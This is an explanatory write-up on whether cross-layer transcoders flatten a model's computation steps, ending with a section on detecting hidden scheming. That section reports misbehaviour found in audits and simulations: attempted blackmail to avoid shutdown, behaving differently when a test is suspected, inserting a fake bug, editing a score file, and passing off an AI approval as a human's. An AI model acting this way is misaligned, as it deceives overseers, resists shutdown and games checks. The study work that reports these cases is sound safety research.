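Researchers train all the layers of a CLT together, so features in layer 1 can reproduce some or all of layer 3's output. A CLT needs many more parameters than PLTs do. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 17 MLPs, so a CLT for it needs 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 sets of decoders, compared with 17 for PLTs. Training a CLT is becoming feasible for academic groups, however. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

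### From a replacement model to a graph

If researchers substitute a CLT for all the MLPs and leave attention in place, they get a replacement model. The one that *Circuit Tracing* describes for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct it as follows:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP.
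2. They fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's version.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt only because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the two models take the same steps.

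Freezing attention can also hide a step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer, "B", to features marking option B as correct. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that part of the computation depended on which tokens the model attended to.

With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so researchers can calculate each arrow in the graph:

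arrow from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × (what *s* has written by the layer of *t* · encoder of *t*)

For a CLT, "what *s* has written" is the sum of its decoders for every layer from its own through the one before *t*, including anything attention has carried to another position. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

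Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the sign of each arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the table of rescaled arrows, the total influence of each node on every other is:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*A* covers direct arrows, *A*² covers paths with two arrows, and so on. Suppose an output gets 40% of its input directly from a token and 60% from a feature that depends only on that token. The token's influence is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, and the average path length is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and remove the rest, which are about 90% of all nodes.

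They also checked the graphs against the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, so longer chains of arrows are less reliable than single arrows.

### Shorter paths in the graph

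*Circuit Tracing* compares the two kinds of transcoder on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Influence that passes only through features, not error terms | 0.61 | 0.37 |

A path of length 2 has only one feature between a token and the output, so the typical CLT path is close to the shortest that can contain a feature. The CLT also has the advantage of explaining much more of the route from prompt to output than a PLT does. In a PLT graph, one missing feature in a chain of duplicates can cut off everything before it.

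Some of the shortening is harmless. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length 7 in which every feature stands for Copenhagen. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1. Counting those seven hops as reasoning steps would make the model's reasoning look much deeper than it is.

But the PLT graph for the same prompt also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other. None of this appears in the CLT graph. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that if the model really does this, the CLT is unfaithful. They can't be sure that it does, because the PLT graph also comes from a substitute for the model.

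### A model with two known steps

To compare a CLT with the truth, researchers need a model whose steps they already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a tiny network that computes:

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, with four neurons in layer 1 and one in layer 2:

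*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

Either *e* or *f* equals 1 if *a* and *b* differ, and either *g* or *h* equals 1 if *c* and *d* differ. The final neuron, *i*, equals 1 only if both pairs differ. For the input *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1, the network works as follows:

1. Layer 1 computes *e* = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and *g* = 1, while *f* and *h* are 0.
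2. Layer 2 computes *i* = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true.

Changing *d* to 1 makes *g* equal 0, and *i* becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Layer 2 can't compute its output without the results from layer 1, so the computation takes two steps.

The researchers then trained a CLT and a pair of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reproduced each layer's output perfectly. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used eight features in layer 1 and none in layer 2.

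Those eight features work as a lookup table. Four of them each match one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. On the input above, one feature activates and writes the correct values of *e* and *g* to the first layer's output and the correct value of *i* to the second's. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that should be zero. When the answer is false, two or three features are active, and their contributions to *i* cancel out.

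It is easy to write a simpler table for *i* by hand. One entry would be:

ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3)

For the input above, this gives ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. Changing any one of the four inputs lowers the sum from 4 to 2, so the result is 0. Three more features with different signs cover the other true cases. Together, the four features give the correct *i* for every input without using *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*.

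The PLTs kept the second step. Their layer-2 encoder read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and it activated only when the answer was true. A PLT needs a layer-2 feature because its layer-1 features can't write to the layer-2 MLP output. But this doesn't guarantee the right arrows. The original inputs were still in the residual stream, so the layer-2 PLT could have applied the same four-entry table to them instead of using the results from layer 1.

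### Why training favours the shortcut

Training rewards a CLT for accurate outputs and few active features, but not for taking the same steps as the model. In the XOR network, a lookup table needs fewer active features than copying the model's steps does. If the features matched the real neurons, each of the four true inputs would activate three of them, such as *e*, *g* and *i*, and each of the eight inputs with only one true XOR would activate one. The total over the 16 inputs would be 4 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 20 activations.

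A CLT could instead have one feature for each of those 12 inputs, for a total of only 12 activations. PLTs could also have one feature per input in layer 1, but they would still need a layer-2 feature that activates on the four true inputs, for a total of 16 activations. The counts in the experiment were different because the researchers standardised the outputs, which turns zeros into nonzero values that the features have to reproduce.

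The cost of extra decoders matters as well. Some CLTs limit only the number of active features, so an active feature can write to more layers for free. Anthropic's version also charges for the size of the decoders, but it joins a feature's decoders into one long vector and measures the length of that. If a feature has *N* decoders of length *w*, the joined vector has length:

√(*w*² + *w*² + … + *w*²) = *w*√*N*

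Charging for each decoder separately would give:

*w* + *w* + … + *w* = *w* *N*

With 16 decoders of length *w*, the joined length is 4*w* and the separate lengths add up to 16*w*. Penalising the joined length favours the shortcut even with two layers. If all activations and decoder lengths are 1, the penalty is 2 for two features that each write to one layer, but √2, or about 1.41, for one feature that writes to both. Penalising the lengths separately gives 2 in both cases, which removes the shortcut's advantage but does not favour the real steps.

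In their 2024 note on cross-layer features, Lindsey and colleagues considered both penalties and used the separate one, which is better for finding features specific to one layer. But they noted that the joined penalty gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features. Anthropic's later CLTs use the joined penalty.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes returning to separate charges. Jakob Hansen reports having tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The rest of Anthropic's penalty may explain why:

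cost of a feature = *λ* × tanh(*k* × activation × decoder length)

Here *k* is a constant, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Suppose the quantity inside the brackets is 1 for a feature with one decoder. Leaving out *λ*, the costs are:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| One feature with one decoder | 0.76 |
| One feature with four decoders, joined | 0.96 |
| One feature with four decoders, lengths added | 0.999 |
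| Four features with one decoder each | 3.05 |

Adding the decoders' lengths barely matters, because the penalty for one feature can never exceed 1. To penalize four decoders as much as four features, researchers would have to apply tanh to each decoder's length separately and add the results. Hansen's experiment was also informal, so it is weak evidence against the proposal.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest jumps, but a CLT could still merge two steps in neighbouring layers, as it did in the XOR network.

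A limit on the number of features, however, makes it harder for a CLT to skip intermediate steps. A lookup table for two XORs needs four entries, and each additional XOR doubles the number. With ten XORs, the table needs 1,024 entries, while the two-step method needs only 21 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that such tables may be impractical in real language models, which could force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps. A CLT with millions of features still has room for many small tables, and only tests on models such as GPT-2 and Gemma can show how often it uses them.

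### Cutting the link between layers

A CLT feature that writes to two layers could mean that both layers compute the same thing, or that the second layer depends on a result from the first. Researchers can distinguish these by cutting the link between the layers:

1. They run the model normally and record what each layer adds to the residual stream.
2. They run it again, but subtract the first layer's contribution from what the second layer reads. They leave that contribution in the stream for everything else.
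3. They check whether the second layer still produces its usual output.

If both layers compute the same feature from earlier information, the second should still compute its share when the first layer's output is hidden from it. In the XOR network, hiding *e* and *g* from layer 2 makes it compute ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and the answer changes from true to false. The CLT wrongly predicts that *i* will stay at 1, because its features read only *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

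Deleting a neuron entirely is less informative. If two layers jointly compute one feature, deleting a neuron in either layer could weaken the output, just as it would in a two-step computation.

The Copenhagen example is harder because a layer has to read a feature before strengthening it, so cutting the link would weaken the signal even though the model computes nothing new. Researchers would have to check what the cut removes or weakens. If Copenhagen is still present but weaker, the second layer was probably only strengthening it. If a different result disappears, such as Denmark, the second layer was probably computing that result from Copenhagen.

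The XOR researchers also treat very different write directions in the first and second layers as clear evidence of two steps. That seems too strong for real models, because Lindsey and colleagues found cross-layer features whose direction changed substantially from layer to layer while they kept responding to the same text. Cutting the link therefore gives better evidence than comparing directions.

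### Whether the right outputs are enough

In the discussion of the XOR experiment, one reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a one-layer MLP can compute the whole function and a CLT that does the same and is always right might be good enough. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1 and checking whether the PLTs did better.

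Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that this is not enough. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would tell them apart. On the one-layer solution, he replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and the model used two steps.

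The handwritten lookup table supports this argument. For all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, its four features add up to exactly the *i* that the real network computes. If *a* and *b* differ by *p*, and *c* and *d* differ by *q*, both give ReLU(*p* + *q* − 3). Testing fractional inputs would therefore show no difference in the final answer, even though the table takes one step and the network takes two.

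Larger inputs reveal a difference between the network and the table. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network gives *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, while the table gives 0. The CLT the researchers trained uses different features, so it might fail on fractional inputs too. The proposed test is worth running, but passing it wouldn't show that a CLT is faithful.

For researchers who only want to predict the network's answers within the range they have tested, the lookup table is still good enough.

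### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

When a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) disagree about the number of steps, there is some reason to trust the PLT more. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a PLT has to match the model after every step, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. For example, two sorting algorithms that have the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same algorithm. A CLT must also match every layer's output, but it can compute a later layer's output in advance.

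Olah also shows that a single-layer transcoder can learn a mechanism that the model does not have. The model in this example computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. When one repeated list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature specifically for that list. Training the transcoder to respond to small input changes in the same way as the model largely removed this feature.

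*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for real models. In later layers, around half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron in the original MLP. The other features varied more between training runs, and their responses to small input changes matched the MLP's poorly. Many of them still represented recognisable concepts, so a feature can be easy to interpret without corresponding to anything stable in the model.

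Anthropic's own tests did not clearly favour PLTs either. When the researchers changed a feature and compared the effects in the original and replacement models, PLTs were slightly more accurate one layer later, but their errors grew slightly faster after that. These tests average over many features and prompts, so they could easily miss cases where a CLT skips one important step.

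## Whether the flattening happens in real language models

The XOR experiment showed that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can flatten two steps into one, but only in a tiny network whose weights the researchers had set by hand. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true steps to compare with an attribution graph. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange's team therefore looked for indirect signs of flattening in two open models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. If training rewards shortcuts, a CLT should rely disproportionately on its early features and too little on its late ones.

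### Crowding in the early layers

For GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, and the researchers aimed for an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had very few. In the PLTs, the number stayed about the same across layers.

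Researchers often train each PLT separately, which might hide a natural concentration of features in one layer. Lange's team trained their PLTs together on a single combined loss, so the PLTs could also have used more features in layers where more were needed to reconstruct GPT-2's activations. The PLTs' features still did not concentrate in one layer, so the activations alone don't explain the crowding.

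For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the team used an existing CLT and existing PLTs to draw attribution graphs for the model's most probable next token. They then calculated how much of the total came from features up to each layer:

share up to layer *n* = positive arrows from features in layers 0 to *n* ÷ positive arrows from features in all layers

This share grew roughly linearly from the bottom of the network to the top with the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

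The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in the main text and 45 in the plot's caption, and doesn't explain the difference. Either number is compatible with the equal mix of memorised passages, handwritten prompts and sentences from the internet that the text describes. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even 15 extra prompts with the opposite pattern would leave a large gap between the two curves. A bigger weakness is that the two kinds of transcoder came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

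Both results fit the theory that CLTs skip steps, but they also fit a CLT that works as intended. In the Copenhagen example, the PLTs repeated one concept in layer after layer, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes as a general tendency, while the CLT represented it only in the early layers. If many concepts persist like this, a CLT's features will be concentrated in the early layers and PLTs' features will be spread evenly, even though neither has skipped a step. The steady rise of the PLT curve is therefore weak evidence that Gemma computes something new at every depth. Lange's team acknowledge that a feature which really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past layers 1 to 9.

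Not every CLT shows the same crowding. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on 12-layer image models, in one version with the same kind of penalty that Anthropic uses. Each layer's own features explained most of that layer's output for tokens that represent patches of an image, while features from many earlier layers contributed for the token that gathers information about the whole image. So the design of a CLT doesn't force all the work into the first layers. This result doesn't contradict the one from Gemma, though, because it comes from image models and is based on contributions to each layer's output instead of arrows in a graph.

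### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The study's most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard text that accompanies much free software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", the next word in the licence. The researchers wanted to know whether the model only recites the text or also draws on its general knowledge of grammar and licences.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features in late layers produce the answer:

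- The sale features raise the score of every form of the word, including "sell", "sold", "selling" and "sale".
- The present-tense-verb features activate on lists of present-tense verbs and raise the scores of such verbs in general, including "edit", "build" and "install".

Together they bring the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%.

The researchers then checked whether the present-tense-verb features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features activated at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and in none of the controls. When the researchers steered the features in the negative direction, at 0.7 times their strength, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a licence the researchers had made up moved the predictions towards "publishing", "printing"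 and "licensing".

The CLT graph for the MIT licence also contains an important sale feature and a feature that activates on every comma in this list of verbs. But the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense-verb features. The features in the CLT graph connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1, which activate either on one specific token or on almost any text.

The two graphs lead to opposed accounts of how Gemma memorises:

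| | PLT graph | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| Verb form | General features for lists of present-tense verbs | No general feature found |
| Choice of "sell" | Features for "and/or" and for software licences activate the sale features | Features for individual tokens activate the sale feature |
| Role of memory | A small correction on top of general knowledge | A lookup table that does all the work |

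The accounts also suggest different behaviour on unfamiliar text. Gemma can apply the same grammar to a licence it has never seen if the PLT graph is right, but if the CLT graph is right, we can infer little from its behaviour on the MIT licence about how it would handle a new one.

### Weighing the two accounts

The steering results favour the PLT account on one point, because Gemma's choice between "sell" and "selling" depends on a direction that also affects verbs in other texts. One wouldn't expect that from a table that stores only this licence. The activation test supports this less firmly because the features, though selective, missed nearly half the lists. With 20 prompts, their true success rate could be from about a third to three quarters.

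Neither test shows when the model computes the verb form. A CLT feature in layer 0 can write the same direction into layer 22 through one of its extra decoders. The direction would then be present in the replacement model and would respond to steering, but the graph would have no node for it. Researchers would have to cut the link between the layers to show that Gemma computes the verb form as a separate step. Lange's team did this only in the XOR network.

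The missing grammar feature is also a somewhat unclear example of lost depth. In the PLT graph, the present-tense-verb features connect directly to the verbs in the prompt. This route has a single feature between the words and the output, so it is as short as a typical route in a CLT graph. In the longer route, Gemma recognises "and/or" and the licence, and uses both to activate the sale features. If that route is real, the CLT graph has lost a step. If only the grammar feature is real, the CLT graph has left out a general mechanism but has not necessarily made the computation look shallower.

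A reader of the study objected that the CLT might have missed one feature in one case. Lange replied that the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that the team was working on more cases. Lange also mentioned that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which ought to be the simplest, and that the team couldn't explain why. This makes the MIT licence a less representative example, since the CLT may have failed on it for a reason unrelated to skipped steps.

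A feature can also seem to be missing because of how researchers search for it. Jacopin compared the two kinds of transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B by choosing features for a target word and measuring how much they raised its probability. The PLT features raised it by 0.986, while the CLT features had almost no effect. But the search had ranked CLT features only by what they write to their own layer. When Jacopin changed it to consider every layer a feature writes to, the CLT features raised the probability by 0.87 to 0.92. The same search failed for both kinds of transcoder in Gemma, although features chosen by hand worked there. Lange's team may not have made this mistake, but their failure to find a counterpart is weaker evidence than a match would have been.

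Finally, the CLT could be right. Lange's team acknowledge that Gemma may use a shallow lookup table for the licence, and that the intermediate structure may be an artefact of the PLTs. In earlier work, they noticed that results that looked solid with PLTs often didn't replicate with CLTs, but that disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong.

### A per-layer transcoder that memorises

The absolute-value model by Olah shows in detail how a PLT can give the right outputs by the wrong method. For each number in a list, the model computes:

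*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

One term handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Each number in the training lists is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A faithful transcoder would learn the same two features for each position, and a transcoder trained on these data does.

Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The faithful solution needs three active features for this list, one for each 1. A transcoder can handle it with only one:

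*y* = *p* × ReLU(*λ* (*p* · *x*) − *b*)

For example, let *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2. Then *p* · *x* is 3 for the repeated list, so the feature's activity is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is exactly *p*. This is the correct answer, and the transcoder produces it with two fewer active features.

The model and the transcoder give different outputs when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the model returns (0.9, 1, 1) in the first three positions. The transcoder's feature has an activity of 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The outputs differ because the transcoder computes all three from all three inputs, while the model computes each one only from its own input.

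Olah found that such features need both a repeated example and pressure towards few active features, and that the product of the two determines whether they appear. The proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the two Jacobians, which are the matrices that give the effect of each input on each output:

penalty = ‖Jacobian of the MLP − Jacobian of the transcoder‖²

Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so training compares their effects on random vectors. This largely removed the memorised feature, but some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah also warns against forcing a perfect match. A real model may spread one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, and a transcoder that reproduced every small side effect would be modelling noise.

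This kind of error makes a model seem to memorise something that it computes by a general rule. It doesn't change the number of steps, because the toy model and the transcoder both take one. Web text contains many copies of the MIT licence, which makes both kinds of transcoder more likely to develop features just for this text. The error could therefore help to explain the CLT's lookup table, or the direct links between the licence's own words and the sale features in the PLT graph. It wouldn't explain why the PLTs found general grammar features, because repetition favours specific features over general ones.

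PLTs have other faults that could produce spurious features. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders of different sizes on a small four-layer language model. When they enlarged a PLT from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller one matched more than one feature in the larger one. If a graph contains several versions of the same concept, a researcher could mistake some of them for separate steps, although the graph would not necessarily show a longer chain.

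### Later tests of cross-layer transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested CLTs on real models in a different way, by asking whether their cross-layer connections correspond to anything in the original MLPs. They used existing CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers:

cross-layer ratio = squared length of decoders for later layers ÷ squared length of all decoders

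A feature with a ratio of 0 behaves like a PLT feature, and one with a ratio near 1 writes almost entirely to later layers. The researchers also measured how closely each feature's input direction matches that of a single neuron in the same layer. Features that matched a neuron more closely tended to write less to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. In late layers, a distinct group of neuron-like features had ratios of around 0.5, while most other features were above 0.8.

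Shabalin and Piotrowski connect this with their results for PLTs, where the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's came almost entirely from neuron-like features. In one comparison on Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP, the neuron-like features alone scored about the same, and the other features together scored about 0.05. If the same holds for CLTs, the features that write most across layers are also the least faithful.

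The researchers didn't compare the Jacobians of the CLTs themselves. A concept that several layers really compute together wouldn't match a single neuron in any of them, so we would also expect a negative correlation from CLTs that work properly. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this part of their study preliminary, and it adds only modest support to the theory.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether transcoders faithfully copy MLPs by varying the transcoders' inputs. They replaced all four MLPs of their small model at once and trained the transcoders to reproduce the model's final output. During training, some transcoders received the original model's activations, while others received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of each MLP should do about equally well in both conditions.

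These transcoders did well only in the condition they were trained in. PLTs trained on clean activations raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested with accumulated errors. PLTs trained with accumulated errors also did badly when tested on clean activations, and CLTs followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying the MLPs.

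This is strong evidence that good outputs don't imply the right mechanism, but it applies less directly to transcoders trained in the usual way, including those that Lange's team trained for GPT-2. These learn to match each layer's output, which leaves less room for compensation. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained some transcoders this way and compared the features from runs with different random starting points. The average similarity of the best matches was 0.81 for PLTs and 0.61 for CLTs. CLT features therefore depend more on the random starting point, although a model may also have several equally good descriptions.

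The obvious check on a CLT graph is to remove one feature and see whether the output changes. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature usually has no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, because the CLTs contain a lot of redundancy. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. If removing a feature changes the output, the feature probably matters, but no change is only weak evidence that the model doesn't take that step.

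### Changing how transcoders learn

Lange's team consider penalising each decoder separately the most promising near-term repair, but they had not tried it when they published. Hansen tried it on Qwen 3, and it barely changed the spread of active features. It also made the sizes of the decoders vary more, which made the rest of the penalty harder to tune. Hansen suggests adding a term that penalises decoder size directly. An even spread wouldn't prove that a CLT was faithful, though, so researchers would also need to test this repair on a network whose steps are known.

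Penalising an uneven spread, which the team also suggests, seems risky for the same reason. They point out that the penalty could make a CLT produce spurious features in layers that do very little. It could also remove a useful warning sign but leave the shortcuts that cause it.

Limiting the layers each feature can write to has a clearer benefit. In a model with 80 layers, an ordinary CLT needs 80 + 79 + … + 1 = 3,240 sets of decoders. If each feature can write to only five layers, the number falls to about 400, and training takes much less compute. However, a concept that persists through the whole network would then need at least 16 features, so the graph would again contain some of the repetition that CLTs were meant to remove.

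The team also propose rewarding features whose activity follows that of real neurons in each layer, which they call a more principled approach. Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments with PLTs give some reason to doubt this approach. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they started each feature in the direction of a neuron. After training, 92% of features still roughly matched a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. But in a similar comparison, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's rose only from 0.225 to 0.238. Features can apparently resemble neurons without responding to small input changes as the MLP does.

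Olah's Jacobian penalty might work better against skipped steps, although Olah tested it only on the absolute-value model. In the XOR network, when the answer is true, raising one active intermediate result by 0.1 raises the final neuron by 0.1. In the flattened CLT, the same change has no effect, because no feature in the second layer is active. The penalty would detect this difference. But it would also penalise a CLT for using one early feature to explain several layers that strengthen the same concept, since each of those layers responds to its input. A penalty strong enough to remove every shortcut might therefore turn a CLT back into a set of PLTs. Lange's team similarly suspect that, with the current design, faithfulness may conflict with the compact graphs that make CLTs attractive.

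Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this conflict by splitting up the model's weights instead of imitating its MLPs. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, and together the pieces add up to the original weights, so no piece can take over a later layer's computation. Their training method removes pieces that seem unnecessary for a given input, including combinations chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible, and requires the output to stay about the same. When they tested the result under the same conditions as the transcoders, the loss rose by a fairly steady 0.32 to 0.42.

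The transcoders still did better in the conditions they were trained for, and a longer search could find combinations that ruined the new method's output. So far, the researchers have applied the new method to a model with only 67 million parameters, and their circuit studies cover pronouns and closing brackets, not multi-hop questions.

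## What these errors mean for detecting hidden scheming

A wrong account of how a model recites a software licence does little harm. The same error could matter much more if the model were scheming. The worry rests on three premises:

- To scheme, a model has to deliberate. It must notice an opportunity, weigh its options and choose what to conceal.
- A model can do some of this deliberation in its activations, without writing it down.
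- A tool that leaves out intermediate steps could then show a direct path from the prompt to the action, with no sign of the scheme.

### Whether scheming needs deliberation

Deliberation seems necessary in new situations. A model that comes across an opportunity for blackmail has to work out that one fact gives it power over somebody and that another gives it a reason to use that power. It probably has no memorised association that it could use instead of reasoning through these steps.

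A practised behaviour may need much less deliberation. If training has often rewarded a model for covering up a certain kind of mistake, the model might do so as automatically as Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines at a fixed width, a task that bypasses the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises this possibility for misaligned behaviour in general. A tool that showed a direct path from prompt to action would then be correct, but the behaviour could be just as harmful. Whether or not such a habit counts as scheming, a search for hidden deliberation won't find it.

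### How much of a plan could go unwritten

Models probably still need to write out long plans, since even GPT-6 Astra seems to manage only four or five steps of recall without writing. A scheme with dozens of dependent stages would presumably leave traces in the chain of thought.

A harmful decision can take only a few steps of reasoning. Blackmail might take two: an affair gives the model leverage over an executive, and a threat to reveal it could stop a planned shutdown. Current models can do two steps without writing them down. A long scheme might also consist of many short decisions, with ordinary written work in between. So models' need to write down longer reasoning is some protection against elaborate plans, but little against a single bad decision.

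### When a missing step matters

Suppose an email assistant reads about the affair and the shutdown, then drafts a message to the executive. A faithful account of its reasoning might go from the affair to leverage, then to a threat, and then to the message. If a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) flattened these steps, as one did in the XOR network, the resulting graph could connect "affair" and "shutdown" directly to the words of the message.

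The missing steps matter most when the model's action looks innocent. If the message contains an open threat, anyone can read it. But a model that fails to report a software bug may have overlooked it, or may have noticed it and decided to say nothing. The output is the same in both cases, so only the intermediate steps distinguish a mistake from concealment. A tool that reports steps the model never took could also make an honest mistake look deliberate.

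So far, the evidence for flattening comes from a toy network and indirect signs in GPT-2 and Gemma, not from a model that schemes. To look for hidden intentions, researchers have mostly used tools that read activations.

### The blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a simulation in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. Before Sonnet had written anything, the J-lens lists included these words:

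- While it read about the affair: "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail"
- While it read about the shutdown: "threat", "survival" and "preservation"
- Just before its reply: "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution"

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, which suggests that Sonnet suspected a test. To find out whether this suspicion affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

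| | Normal runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Sonnet therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test. It still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

The drop from 71% to 3% does not establish that Sonnet suspected a simulation any less. J-lens directions dispose a model to say particular words, so removing the direction for "simulation" could stop Sonnet from saying that it is in one, even if it still suspects so. The change in behaviour is better evidence that the suspicion weakened. But the researchers compared only these two conditions, and general disruption to the model could have caused some of the 13 attempts. Removing 28 unrelated directions would have tested this.

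Sonnet wrote down its suspicion in most normal runs, and in some altered runs it wrote that blackmail was its only option, so this is also not an example of fully unwritten scheming. Anyone reading the chain of thought in those runs would have seen the problem too.

### Misbehaviour in Opus 4.6

Some cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release are closer to what the safety argument describes. In each, Gurnee and colleagues found words in the J-lens that nothing in the nearby text suggested:

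- Opus failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before it had written any word connected with deception.
- When it was supposed to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.
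- It had another AI agent approve one of its actions, then presented the approval as a human's. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.
- It replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and didn't mention the change. "Secret" appeared just after the wrong result arrived.

The researchers chose these cases because they already knew that Opus had done something wrong or undisclosed. The cases show that the J-lens can pick up signs of misbehaviour, but they don't show how often the same words would appear in transcripts where nothing is wrong.

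### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can get a better comparison by deliberately training a model to misbehave. One such model was first trained on invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Safety training corrected its behaviour in conversation but not in coding.

Gurnee and colleagues gave four versions of this model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit-card numbers. They made each reply start with "I" and counted how often words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens at that point. These words were common in all three versions trained on the documents and almost absent from the version that was not.

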